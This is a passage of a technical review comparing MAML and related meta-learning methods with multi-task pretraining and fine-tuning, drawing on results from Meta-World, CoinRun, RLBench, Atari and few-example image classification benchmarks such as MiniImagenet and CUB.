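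| 10 demonstrations | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

Patacchiola and colleagues found no significant difference between these two methods with 25 or more demonstrations. The multi-task policy did as well as MAML with one demonstration, so training on many variants seems to explain the early advantage better than optimising for performance after adaptation does.

The long adaptation may have put MAML at a disadvantage. MAML is trained to improve over a short inner loop, and in the regression examples, using different numbers of steps in training and testing moved its starting point away from the best one. Patacchiola and colleagues chose the long adaptation because it gave better results in their trials, and they treated all the methods equally. The comparison is fair, since an engineer would do the same with a real robot, but it doesn't measure performance after one step.

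The evaluation is also narrow. It mainly measured how closely each policy copied the expert, not the policy's return, because some experts performed worse than the policies copying them. A low error is therefore evidence of good imitation, but only indirect evidence of good running.

### Reruns on Meta-World in 2025 and 2026

The recent experiments on these benchmarks do not repeat Gao and Sener's comparison. Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, trained MAML with TRPO on ML10 and tested it on the five held-out skills. It succeeded in 21.0% of attempts on the training skills and 13.2% on the held-out ones. Held-out success ranged from 42% for closing a door to 0% for both pulling a lever and placing an object on a shelf, with 20% for sweeping an object into a hole and 4% for opening a drawer. MAML had reached 80% success at opening a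 door in training, so its best held-out result came on the skill most similar to one it had already learned.

Success on the held-out skills was at first higher than on the training skills, then levelled off and declined slightly while success on the training skills kept improving. Atamuradov takes this as a sign that MAML overfits the training skills. On drawer opening and shelf placing, the first update helped, but later ones added little to the return or lowered it, much like the negative adaptation on the cheetah.

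The only baseline was an untrained policy. Ordinary multi-task training would probably beat that too, so the experiment is evidence that MAML learned something useful, but not that its objective was responsible. The run was also short. Its 300 updates used about 18 million simulator steps by the data-budget formula, which is 3% of the 600 million in Gao and Sener's experiment. In their tests, MAML overtook the average objective on ML10 only with large amounts of data, so a low score after a short run does not contradict their results.

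McLean and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with ten random seeds on both ML10 and ML45. With the current reward functions, they found no statistical difference between MAML and RL². One of their multi-task methods, Soft Modularization, which combines network modules differently for each skill, reached 84.9% on MT10 with the same rewards. That figure cannot be compared with MAML's scores on ML10, because policies on MT10 receive the skill label and the goal and are tested only on skills they were trained on.

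The same benchmark can reveal more about the task in one paper than in another. The original Meta-World design hides the goal position in ML10 and ML45. According to *METTA* (2026), which proposes a test-time adaptation method, its baselines follow a standard convention of hiding the goal in ML1 but including it in ML10 and ML45. A policy that sees the goal has less to learn by trial and error, which should narrow MAML's advantage over a single unadapted policy.

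*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) treats the two objectives as answers to different problems. It describes domain randomisation as the zero-shot case of MAML-style training, in which the policy is used in the test environment without adapting. This division is reasonable if a robot has no time to practise, but it leaves out MAML's most direct competitor, which is training on the average objective and then fine-tuning.

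Gao and Sener's result therefore remains the best evidence on matched budgets, but these newer studies don't resolve the problem of its untuned test-time steps. A rerun that tuned the step size for both objectives on separate validation tasks would settle much of the doubt about the running robots, but it would reveal less about unfamiliar skills. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) notes that MAML, RL² and PEARL all rely on training tasks that cover the kinds of variation a robot meets later, and that Meta-World showed how poorly such methods generalise beyond narrow families of tasks.

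## Fine-tuning on tasks unlike those in training

Most of the matched comparisons test the policy on variations of a task it was trained on. Mandi and colleagues instead compared multi-task training with three meta-learning methods on unfamiliar tasks, and concluded that multi-task training followed by fine-tuning does as well as meta-learning or better.

The agents act from images rather than exact positions and speeds. The comparison uses Reptile as its gradient-based meta-learning method, and RL² and PEARL as methods that adapt without changing the network's weights. Within each benchmark, all methods use the same underlying reinforcement-learning algorithm. Because RL² needs fresh episodes and PEARL reuses old ones, RL² is tested only on the first benchmark and PEARL only on the other two.

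| Benchmark | Pretraining | Test tasks | Adaptation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 100 to 10,000 levels, 100 million steps | 20 new levels | 2 million steps | multi-task training beat Reptile; RL² did not improve |
| RLBench | 10 manipulation tasks | 1 new task | practice after 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations | multi-task training matched Reptile; both beat PEARL |
| Atari | up to 10 games, 1 million steps | 5 new games | 100,000 steps | no method reliably beat training from scratch |

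### CoinRun, RLBench and Atari

In CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite, the agent dodges obstacles to reach a gold coin, and each level has its own layout and colours. After pretraining on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, the multi-task agent learned new levels faster than Reptile and finished with a higher score in all three cases. Pretraining on more levels improved the zero-shot performance of both agents, but improved the multi-task agent's more.

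Part of Reptile's problem arose during pretraining. The average rewards on the training levels were:

| Training levels | Multi-task | Reptile | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

These scores measure a single policy on all the levels, which Reptile does not optimise for, so a somewhat lower score is expected. But Reptile also collected each batch of experience on one level, and 100 million steps made only about 1,500 batches, so it trained on at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 levels. The multi-task agent mixed levels within every batch. Some of Reptile's deficit is probably optimisation error caused by this design. This error cannot explain all of the deficit, because with 100 levels the two agents did almost equally well in training and the multi-task agent still adapted better.

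CoinRun levels are also variations of one game, although their differences are visible on the screen. Multi-task training thus won most clearly on the test closest to its training.

RLBench is closer to a test of new tasks. A simulated robot arm works from camera images and gets a reward only when it completes the task. Mandi and colleagues held out five of 11 tasks, one at a time: lifting the lid off a saucepan, pushing a button, lifting an object, picking up a cup and turning on a lamp. For each held-out task, the agents trained on the other ten, with five expert demonstrations of each. They then practised the held-out task after seeing zero, one or two demonstrations of it.

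With no demonstrations, the multi-task agent and Reptile did equally well, and both did much better than PEARL and an agent trained from scratch. Demonstrations helped the agent trained from scratch more than the pretrained ones. On the training tasks, too, neither objective was consistently better. The multi-task agent succeeded more often in three of the five splits and Reptile in the other two, with uncertainties of about ten percentage points.

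The multi-task agent could do some of the new tasks before any practice. It pushed the button in 63% of attempts and picked up the cup in 36%, but had almost no success on the other three tasks. The learning algorithm works in two stages, first choosing a region of the scene and then zooming in to choose the arm's exact position. Updating only the second stage worked almost as well as updating both. Mandi and colleagues infer that pretraining taught the agent which objects to interact with, and that how to handle an object is more specific to each task.

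The Atari test games were Pong, Assault, Battle Zone, Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Training from scratch was competitive with all the other methods. Pretraining with Reptile on ten games gave a clear advantage on Assault but did worse than training from scratch on Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Mandi and colleagues suspect that the games have little in common that an agent could transfer.

Short pretraining is another possible reason. One million steps split equally over ten games gives 100,000 steps per game, the same number that each agent then had on the new game. An agent that has barely learned the training games has little to transfer, whichever objective it was trained with. The Atari results therefore provide little evidence for choosing between the two objectives.

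### Why PEARL and RL² barely adapted

On RLBench, PEARL started at about the same level as the multi-task agent and Reptile but then did not improve. Its initial success must therefore have come from training on varied tasks rather than from adaptation.

Mandi and colleagues attribute the failure to training tasks that are too easy to recognise. If the scene shows a saucepan, the agent can choose its actions without using its past experience, so the part of the network that summarises experience doesn't need to learn anything useful. Yin and colleagues found the same problem with MAML in supervised learning.

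Two smaller experiments support this explanation. PEARL did adapt to unseen colours when the tasks were to push buttons of different colours, although every method could already do these tasks to some extent without adaptation. PEARL also did about as well as the multi-task agent and Reptile on three new Atari games when Mandi and colleagues updated its weights by gradient descent. Its pretrained weights were therefore about as good a starting point as the others, and the problem was its way of adapting.

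RL² did not improve on new CoinRun levels in two million steps of play. The same explanation probably applies, since most of what the agent needs is on the screen and remembering earlier attempts at a level adds little. RL² also has to fit everything it learns about a level into two recurrent layers of 256 units, whereas fine-tuning can change every weight in the network.

### What the design favours

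Four features of these experiments favour the average objective in this comparison. The most important are the use of Reptile instead of MAML and the absence of task ambiguity.

Mandi and colleagues chose Reptile because it is simple and works whether or not the algorithm reuses old data. But it is the closest of the common gradient-based methods to multi-task training, since it weights the bonus for steep task gradients a quarter as heavily as MAML does. It also gives the starting policy no credit for collecting useful data. A tie between Reptile and multi-task training on RLBench is therefore weak evidence that full MAML would also tie. Full MAML might have done worse than Reptile, though, because its second derivatives add noise and computation when the network processes images.

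Mandi and colleagues assume that the agent can recognise every task on sight, which removes the main weakness of the average objective. The assumption is reasonable for a robot whose camera shows distinct objects, but less so when the same scene allows several goals, such as opening or closing a drawer.

Mandi and colleagues say that ten training tasks may also be too few to learn representations that transfer well, which would hurt both objectives. The shortage probably hurts the post-adaptation objective more, since each task is one example of how to adapt, and in Gao and Sener's regression simulations the average objective often did better when tasks were scarce. But more tasks would not necessarily have helped Reptile catch up, because on CoinRun it fell further behind on the training levels as their number grew.

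Reptile took three updates per inner loop on CoinRun and five on Atari, but the agents then fine-tuned for far longer. An advantage in the first few updates could disappear in that time. That possibility doesn't explain the CoinRun result, where the multi-task agent also learned faster, but it makes the tie on RLBench less informative about which starting point is better for an agent with very little time to practise.

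These objections limit what we can conclude from the experiments about MAML in principle. They matter less to an engineer who has a few recognisable training tasks and can fine-tune for a long time. Multi-task training is the sensible default for that engineer, since it did at least as well as MAML and is simpler.

### Scores on Meta-World's new skills

In the original Meta-World experiments, Yu and colleagues measured these success rates:

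| Method | ML10, training skills | ML10, new skills | ML45, training skills | ML45, new skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

Each figure is the highest success rate in a run, averaged over ten random seeds, so the figures overstate the performance of all three methods. Good performance on the training skills is a poor guide to transfer. RL² succeeded on ML10's training skills about twice as often as MAML, but led by only four points on the new skills. On ML45, RL² did much better than MAML on the training skills but worse on the new ones.

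The table compares meta-learning methods only with one another. Yu and colleagues also trained multi-task agents, but only on MT10 and MT50, which contain no new skills. Gao and Sener later compared MAML with training on the average objective. MAML overtook it on ML10 only after a lot of training, and neither method kept the lead on ML45.

Later runs of MAML have given very different scores. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.3% on ML10's new skills, close to the original score, but only 12.5% on ML45's, less than a third of the original score there. Atamuradov's score on ML10's new skills was less than half of the original. Atamuradov listed eight training skills instead of the usual ten, leaving out pushing and pick-and-place. After training, MAML reached for a point successfully in only 3% of attempts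 and never opened the window. An agent that has not learned to reach has little to transfer to harder skills, so the low test score is probably due more to weak training than to a limit of MAML.

In their 2025 revision of the benchmark, McLean and colleagues explain why the undocumented change in rewards affected the methods differently. The old reward for picking up and placing an object could reach about 1,200 per time step, while the new one never exceeds 10. RL² takes raw rewards as input, and large, uneven inputs make a network hard to train. MAML doesn't take rewards as input, and its updates use reward estimates adjusted by a simple linear model, so the scale matters less.

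McLean and colleagues also found that MAML did about equally well whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 skills. The held-out skills differ between ML10 and ML45, so this is not a clean test of whether more training tasks help, but it suggests that going from 10 to 45 skills is not enough for a large improvement. McLean and colleagues call the overall performance modest and recommend benchmarks with many more kinds of task, to fill the gap between ML1 and ML10.

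### Fine-tuning without meta-learning on Meta-World

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) pretrained two agents on the training skills of ML10 and ML45 for 50 million steps, with no inner loop. One was MuZero, which plans its actions using learned predictions of rewards and values. The other was a similar Q-learning agent that does not plan. They tested both agents on the new skills before and after fine-tuning for 10 million steps.

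| Split and agent | Training skills | New skills, zero-shot | New skills, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML10, Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| ML10, MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| ML45, Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| ML45, MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |

After fine-tuning, both agents did about twice as well or better on the new skills than MAML and RL² did in the original benchmark. Mandi and colleagues cite this as a case where fine-tuning beat meta-learning. But Anand and colleagues say the test scores are not directly comparable, because their agents got far more data on the new skills. Their agents had 10 million steps, a fifth as many as in pretraining, whereas MAML and RL² had to adapt from a few episodes.

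To measure how much of the 94% came from pretraining, Anand and colleagues also trained agents on the new skills from scratch. The pretrained agents lost less reward while learning, but Anand and colleagues describe the transfer as weak. Most of the final success evidently came from long practice on the new skills. The same kinds of agent succeeded on almost every attempt at ML1, where only the positions change, so the difficulty comes from the change of skill.

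Anand and colleagues suggest that exploration may be the main obstacle. Even an agent that already knows how the arm and the objects move must still find out what the new task rewards. They suggest that MAML and RL² may have done well with so little data because meta-learning taught the agents to explore better. This argument is stronger for RL² than for MAML, whose original update does not reward exploration.

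### Is multi-task optimisation the bottleneck?

Under both objectives, the agent must learn many training tasks at once, and agents often fail to do so. In the original Meta-World experiments, the best multi-task agent succeeded in 68.3% of attempts on 10 skills and 38.5% on 50, even though it was given a label for each skill. Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, argue that this problem limits meta-learning long before adaptation does.

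They attribute the problem to differences in the scale of returns between tasks. Many agents train a critic, a network that predicts future return, by minimising its squared error. Suppose one task has returns of about 1,000, another has returns of about 10, and the critic is wrong by 10% on each. The squared errors are 10,000 and 1, so training concentrates almost entirely on the task with the larger returns. Tasks with equal maximum rewards can also have this problem, because an agent learns the easy ones first and their returns grow earlier.

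AMAGO-2 changes both the critic and the policy. The critic sorts returns into bins on a compressed scale, so a 10% error adds about the same loss on every task. The policy learns to imitate past actions that the critic scores above the policy's current average. The agent has a transformer-based memory and receives no task labels.

On ML45's training skills, AMAGO-2's success rate after 100 million steps was more than double the original RL² result. Grigsby and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with video games. They trained each agent on five Procgen games, with CoinRun's rewards multiplied by 100 and another game's divided by 10. An ordinary agent kept most of its performance on CoinRun but failed to improve on the other four games. The change in rewards affected AMAGO-2's agent much less.

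This is strong evidence that the scale of returns harms training on many tasks, but it doesn't show that fixing the problem leads to transfer. Grigsby and colleagues report ML45 results for the training skills only, and they consider it unrealistic to learn to adapt to new tasks from 45 training tasks without further assumptions. The earlier ML10 scores support their caution. RL² succeeded on 87% of attempts at the training skills and 36% at the new ones. MuZero succeeded on 98% at the training skills and, before fine-tuning, 27% at the new ones. Both agents had largely solved the optimisation problem on the ten training skills but still transferred poorly.

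AMAGO-2 also strengthens the baseline for MAML, because it maximises average return over the training tasks and relies on memory to adapt. Fixing the return scale seems to help this kind of agent more than it helps MAML. When McLean and colleagues replaced Meta-World's old rewards with the new ones, which have a similar scale for every skill, all their multi-task methods improved, but MAML's scores did not change measurably.

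### Robot and game agents since AMAGO-2

Later work has mostly kept the average objective and looked for better ways to identify the task. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) trains a network to turn each step of experience into features. It assumes that rewards and next states in every task are linear functions of these features, with different coefficients for each task. A formula gives the exact probability distribution of the coefficients after every step, and the policy receives the current estimate as an input. Only this estimate changes at test time, so the method needs no gradient steps then.

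You and Kurniawati compared their method with eight others, including MAML, RL², PEARL and the predecessor of AMAGO-2. Their method had the highest overall zero-shot score on new tasks for both running robots and Meta-World. Zero-shot ranking suits methods that adapt during an episode, but puts MAML at a disadvantage unless it takes its gradient steps first.

*METTA* (October 2026) adds memory to test-time adaptation. Because the agent can see the goal in ML10 and ML45, its memory mainly needs to track which skill the task requires.

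Robot policies that learn from demonstrations follow a similar pattern. Shang and colleagues compare their method with four recent policies, each trained on demonstrations of all the training tasks at once. They also describe systems that take a demonstration as input at test time and never update their weights. These robot and game agents are normally trained jointly on the training tasks first, and then rely on fine-tuning, memory or a demonstration.

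Shang and colleagues returned to the post-adaptation objective and included second derivatives. They applied MAML to DP3, a policy that takes a 3D point cloud of the scene as input and produces arm movements by gradually refining random noise. Each task came with ten expert demonstrations. On ML10, they trained one DP3 jointly and one with MAML, then fine-tuned both on each new skill for 200 updates. Their own method, DAMI, also uses MAML but gives the policy a written instruction and a complete demonstration as inputs.

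| Policy | Training skills, no fine-tuning | New skills, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DP3, joint training | 82.2% ± 0.8 | 48.9% ± 7.2 |
| DP3, MAML | 81.7% ± 0.9 | 55.1% ± 6.7 |
| DAMI | 87.2% ± 2.0 | 56.8% ± 2.4 |

Comparing the two versions of DP3 isolates the effect of the training objective. MAML leads by 6.2 points on the new skills, but the standard deviations come from only three evaluation seeds, and the lead is about one standard error. The scores also average the five best checkpoints for each skill, which can favour a method with erratic results. The experiment is consistent with either a real advantage for MAML or no difference.

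The training settings make a large effect unlikely. The inner loop takes one ordinary gradient step with a step size of 0.0001, so the two objectives are nearly the same unless the gradients are very large. Consistent with this, the two versions have almost identical success rates on the training skills. At test time, the policy takes 200 steps with a different optimiser, and training with a single tiny inner step hardly prepares it for that.

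On ML45's new skills, DAMI and the jointly trained DP3 both succeeded in 37.5% of attempts, even though DAMI also received the instruction and the demonstration. On the training skills, DAMI succeeded in 79.1% of attempts and DP3 in 47.2%, so the extra inputs probably help the policy tell many known skills apart. On five new RLBench tasks, DAMI averaged 10.8% and DP3 9.9%. Nearly all of that success came from opening a door, and on the other four tasks neither policy succeeded in more than 1% of attempts.

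## Few-example image classification and what the networks learn

Image classification, like imitation learning, removes differences in the data that each starting point collects, since researchers give every model the same labelled pictures.

The usual benchmark is MiniImagenet, which has 100 classes of photographs with 600 images each. In the most common split, researchers train on 64 classes, use 16 to tune settings and test on the remaining 20. Each test task uses five of the test classes, with one labelled image per class, or five in the easier version. The model adapts to these images and then classifies other images from the same five classes. Random guessing scores 20%. MAML trains on tasks of the same form, drawn from the 64 training classes.

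These experiments also need far fewer resources than those on robots, because a classifier can take ten gradient steps on the same five images, whereas a robot policy needs new episodes for every step. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, trained MAML and a pretrained competitor in less than a day each on one graphics processor. Accuracy is also easy to measure precisely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, tested each method on 600 tasks with 80 unlabelled images each, enough to measure its accuracy to within about one percentage point.

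Most of the direct comparisons date from 2017 to 2023 and use networks that are small by current standards.

### MAML's early lead

Finn and colleagues reported that MAML reached 48.70% accuracy with one labelled image per class, compared with 28.86% for fine-tuning a pretrained network. With five images per class, the figures were 63.11% and 49.79%. Matching networks, a method designed for this kind of test, also did worse than MAML, reaching 43.56% with one image.

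The 20-point lead over fine-tuning is weaker evidence for the post-adaptation objective than it looked. Finn and colleagues took the fine-tuning result from earlier work instead of running that baseline themselves. The same earlier work included a baseline that gave each new image the label of the most similar labelled one. This simpler method reached 41.08%, closing more than half of the gap.

### Stronger pretraining baselines

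Chen and colleagues built a better baseline, in which they first trained one network to distinguish all the training classes. For each test task, they then replaced the last layer and trained the new one on the labelled images, keeping the other layers frozen. Papers on image classification often call this "fine-tuning", although only the last layer changes.

Pretraining with a fixed label for each class is a form of multi-task training, but it avoids the conflict that shuffling labels creates.

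Data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images) raised this baseline's accuracy from 36.35% to 42.11% with one image per class and from 54.50% to 62.53% with five. MAML reached 46.47% and 62.71% in the same experiments, so it had almost no lead with five images. Chen and colleagues then changed the last layer to score each class by the angle between the image's features and a vector for that class. This cosine classifier encourages the network to give images of the same class similar features.

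They also repeated the experiments with deeper networks and with CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. All accuracies below are percentages for telling five classes apart.

| Images | Network | Labelled images per class | Pretraining, linear classifier | Pretraining, cosine classifier | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImagenet | 4 layers | 1 | 42.11 | 48.24 | 46.47 |
| MiniImagenet | 18 layers | 1 | 51.75 | 51.87 | 49.61 |
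| MiniImagenet | 4 layers | 5 | 62.53 | 66.43 | 62.71 |
| MiniImagenet | 18 layers | 5 | 74.27 | 75.68 | 65.72 |
| CUB | 4 layers | 5 | 64.16 | 79.34 | 75.75 |
| CUB | 18 layers | 5 | 82.85 | 83.58 | 83.47 |

On the bird dataset, the deeper network nearly eliminated the differences between the methods. On MiniImagenet with five images per class, it raised the linear baseline's accuracy by almost 12 points and MAML's by only three. MAML's early lead therefore depended partly on the small network commonly used at the time.

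In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the same idea further. They pretrained a 12-layer network on all the training classes, froze it and fitted a linear classifier to its features for each test task. This method reached 62.02% accuracy on MiniImagenet with one image per class and 79.64% with five, about the same as MetaOptNet, the gradient-based method that Wang and colleagues later compared with multi-task training.

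The choice of classifier accounted for several points of accuracy. With one labelled image per class, giving each test image the class of its nearest labelled example gave 56.29%, and a linear classifier gave 58.74%. Scaling every feature vector to the same length raised the linear classifier to 61.56%, and augmenting the labelled images raised it to 62.02%. Tian and colleagues then trained a second copy of the network to match the first copy's predictions as well as the true labels, which raised accuracy to 64.82%.

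The 62.02% result is not directly comparable with MAML's 48.70%, because Finn and colleagues used a much smaller network. With a four-layer network, the pretraining method scored 55.25%, still 6.5 points above MAML, but its layers were twice as wide as MAML's.

When Tian and colleagues gave each training task its own last layer instead of merging all the classes into one problem, accuracy fell from 62.02% to 58.53%. A network that must tell 64 classes apart probably has to preserve more detail than one that only separates a few classes at a time. Merging requires labels that mean the same thing in every task, whereas MAML only requires labels that show which images within a task belong together. *The Role of Global Labels in Few-Shot Classification* (2021) argues that access to shared labels may make meta-learning too easy, and proposes inferring them by grouping similar images from different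 tasks.

Implementation choices can matter as much as the choice between objectives. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) reran the cosine version of Chen and colleagues' baseline with an 18-layer network and got 50.84% accuracy with one image per class. Changing the classifier, image processing, network and length of training, and replacing the Adam optimiser with SGD at a larger batch size, raised accuracy to 59.19%. The optimiser and its settings alone accounted for 5.6 points of the gain. A comparison in which one method gets the better optimiser is therefore weak evidence about the objectives.

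### What the inner loop changes

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, investigated why MAML works on these tests. Its starting point might let the whole network change quickly for each task, or it might already contain good features, so that the network only needs a new classifier on top of them. Finn and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that adaptation might mainly change the top layer.

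Raghu and colleagues trained a network with standard MAML, then prevented some layers from adapting at test time. When all four convolutional layers were frozen and only the last layer adapted, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one image per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also measured the similarity between each layer's output before and after adaptation, where 1 means identical. It was above 0.9 for the convolutional layers and below 0.5 for the last layer. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

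They then removed the inner loop for all layers except the last during training as well, producing ANIL. On MiniImagenet, ANIL reached 46.7% accuracy with one image per class and 61.5% with five. On Omniglot's 20-character test, with one example of each character, it reached 96.2%, compared with 93.7% for MAML. ANIL's training updates were about 1.7 times as fast as MAML's, roughly the same speedup as first-order MAML, and its adaptation at test time was about four times as fast.

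Even the last layer was unnecessary at test time. Raghu and colleagues removed it from a network trained with ANIL and classified each new image by its similarity to the labelled ones. This gave accuracies of 48.0% and 62.2% without any gradient steps.

These results help explain why multi-task features do as well as MAML's. If adaptation hardly changes the features, MAML mainly learns features on which a simple classifier works well. Pretraining on all the classes does much the same, because its last layer is a simple classifier. The inner loop can still influence which features the network learns, but only through the classifier it adapts during training.

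Raghu and colleagues' own comparison favoured MAML. They pretrained the same four-layer network in several ways and classified new images by similarity, with one labelled image per class:

| How the network learned its features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4% |
| ANIL | 48.0% |
| All training classes merged into one problem | 39.7% |
| Random features, no training | 32.9% |
| All tasks together, with one shared last layer | 26.5% |

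Training on all tasks with a shared last layer is the strictest form of the average objective, and it did worse than no training at all. This is unsurprising because the labels were shuffled between tasks. The 39.7% for merged classes seems too low to be a fair estimate of pretraining, since Tian and colleagues reached 55.25% with a network of the same depth. Better training and a better classifier would probably have changed the ranking.

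### Test images unlike the training images

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a different dataset from the one used for training. They trained an 18-layer network on MiniImagenet's everyday objects and tested it on CUB's birds, with five labelled images per class. The linear pretraining baseline reached 65.57% accuracy, the cosine version 62.04% and MAML 51.34%.

Part of this 14-point gap comes from the adaptation procedure. The baseline trained its new last layer for 100 steps, while MAML took only a few. When Chen and colleagues gave MAML 100 steps too, its accuracy improved a lot, especially on the birds. They concluded that MAML had lagged because it adapted too little. A comparison of starting points should therefore tune the number of steps for both methods, as in reinforcement learning.

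MAML can outperform a linear baseline even when the test images come from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues trained both methods on handwritten characters from Omniglot, with the Latin alphabet removed, and tested them on digits and Latin letters from another collection. With one example per class, MAML scored 72.04% and the baseline 63.94%. With five examples, MAML led by about two points. They attribute the baseline's lower scores to overfitting caused by the lack of data augmentation in these experiments.

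Huisman and colleagues investigated why MAML and Reptile often outperform pretraining when test images resemble the training images, while pretraining often wins when they don't. They began with two artificial tasks that share one parameter. One task's loss is a bowl centred on 5, and the other's is a bowl centred on 100 that flattens into a gentle slope below 50. Minimising the average loss leads to a point near 5, because the gentle slope contributes only a small gradient, and from there the other optimum is hard to reach. With 25 inner steps, MAML learns a starting point of about 85, from which it can reach both optima. With only five, it also gets stuck if training begins on the gentle slope. The earlier regression examples could not show this advantage of MAML because all their losses were simple bowls.

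On real images, they found that MAML specialises in learning from very little data. When they tested it with one labelled image per class, its accuracy fell as the number of labelled images per class in the training tasks grew. An engineer who expects one example per class would therefore do better to train MAML on tasks with the same limit. MAML's learned last layer also helped, since replacing it with random values at test time lowered accuracy, and further gradient steps did not close the gap. This doesn't contradict Raghu and colleagues, who replaced the last layer with a similarity rule that needs no training.

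Huisman and colleagues measured how broad the features were by freezing each network and training a new last layer, with plenty of data, to separate all the test classes at once. Pretraining on merged classes gave the best accuracy in every case. MAML's accuracy on this test fell as the network became deeper. Huisman and colleagues therefore suggest that MAML learns narrower features suited to its training distribution, while a pretrained network has a wider range of features to use when the images change.

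The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On MiniImagenet, the MAML networks with narrower features were usually better at learning from one example. The relationship was just as strong in one-example tests on birds after training on MiniImagenet, where the explanation predicts that broad features should help most. These correlations come from three network designs with five runs each. With the four-layer network, MAML also had the highest accuracy of the three methods in all settings, including those where the test images differed from the training images. Network depth therefore matters as well as the similarity between training and test images.

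Changing the features too little during adaptation may also limit MAML on unfamiliar images. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a variant whose inner loop adapts the features and keeps the last layer fixed, beat MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset than the training images.

### Effect sizes on 21 benchmarks

In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier comparisons of pretraining and meta-learning often used different networks for each. On each of 21 benchmarks, they trained one network with MAML and one by pretraining, using the same architecture and optimiser, until both stopped improving. For each test task, they then gave the pretrained network a new last layer and adapted the MAML network with five or ten gradient steps.

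They measured the results by effect size, the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation of accuracy across test tasks. A positive value favours pretraining. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. They also measured each dataset's diversity by summarising many tasks with a fixed network and averaging the distance between the summaries.

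The average effect size was 0.0909 on the less diverse datasets, in favour of pretraining, and −0.105 on the more diverse ones, in favour of MAML. In most of their experiments, one percentage point of accuracy corresponded to an effect size of about 0.06, so each average amounts to less than two points. They counted any difference below one point as no difference and left these cases out of the averages.

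| Datasets | No difference | Pretraining better | MAML better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less diverse | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| More diverse | 18 | 6 | 18 |

On the less diverse datasets, the average difference between the methods is small, but the differences on individual datasets are large. Pretraining led by more than one standard deviation on textures, and MAML led by about as much on birds. At the rate above, that is a gap of about 17 points or more, so an engineer who chose a method by the average would often choose badly.

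Diversity explains less of this than the averages suggest. MAML did better on the three least diverse datasets, two of small everyday photographs and one of aircraft. Pretraining did best on flowers, textures and abstract art, which are more diverse than those three, though Miranda and colleagues still class them as less diverse. Within the less diverse group, then, greater diversity tends to favour pretraining, the reverse of the pattern in the averages. The result for the more diverse group also depends heavily on one dataset, because half of MAML's 18 wins there came from networks of different widths trained on the same images.

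These experiments are good evidence that neither objective is generally better at few-example classification when both use the same network and optimiser. Miranda and colleagues still consider MAML harder to train, partly because it needs more memory. They did not test what happens when the images change, leaving that for later work.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The finding about features carries over, at least to simple control tasks. Raghu and colleagues compared ANIL with MAML on three of the original robot problems, with three random seeds each:

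| Task | MAML, average return | ANIL, average return |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, forwards or backwards | 170.4 ± 21.0 | 363.2 ± 14.8 |
| Cheetah, target speed | −139.0 ± 18.9 | −120.9 ± 6.3 |
| Point, random goal | −20.3 ± 3.2 | −20.1 ± 2.3 |

ANIL did at least as well on all three. Its large lead on the cheetah that runs forwards or backwards may be partly due to a weak run of MAML, whose returns did not match the original ones. But the experiment shows that adapting the last layer can be enough to reverse the cheetah's direction. The lower layers can represent the body's movements in a way that serves both directions, while the last layer determines which actions to take. Each problem consists of variations on a single task, so the results don't show whether a robot can learn a new skill by adapting only the last layer.

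Pretraining's success with images carries over less well to reinforcement learning, because in image classification the labelled examples identify the task. Five labelled pictures show which animals the model has to separate and which number stands for each. Every method gets this information, however poor its starting point, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to discover its task by acting.

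Researchers also cannot always merge reinforcement-learning tasks as Chen and Tian merged classes. Merging 64 classes into one problem removes the conflict between tasks, because one network can give each class its own output. The conflict remains for a cheetah that cannot observe which direction it should run. Tian and colleagues say that MAML may still be the better choice in meta-reinforcement learning, though the case for it is weaker when the agent can recognise each task from its observations.

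### Larger pretrained networks

Few-example classification now often starts from networks trained on far more images than MiniImagenet contains. One of them is CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions and can classify images given only the class names. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026), CLIP averages 64.1% accuracy on 11 datasets before it is given any labelled examples, ranging from 23.9% on aircraft to 93.3% on a set of common objects.

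Because this starting point is so strong, research has moved to how to fine-tune it. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* finds that updating all of CLIP on a few examples fails with the Adam optimiser but succeeds with SGD. This qualifies the older advice to freeze everything except the last layer. Tian and colleagues had found that freezing gave 61.1% accuracy, compared with the 57.73% that fine-tuning had given for a network of the same design.

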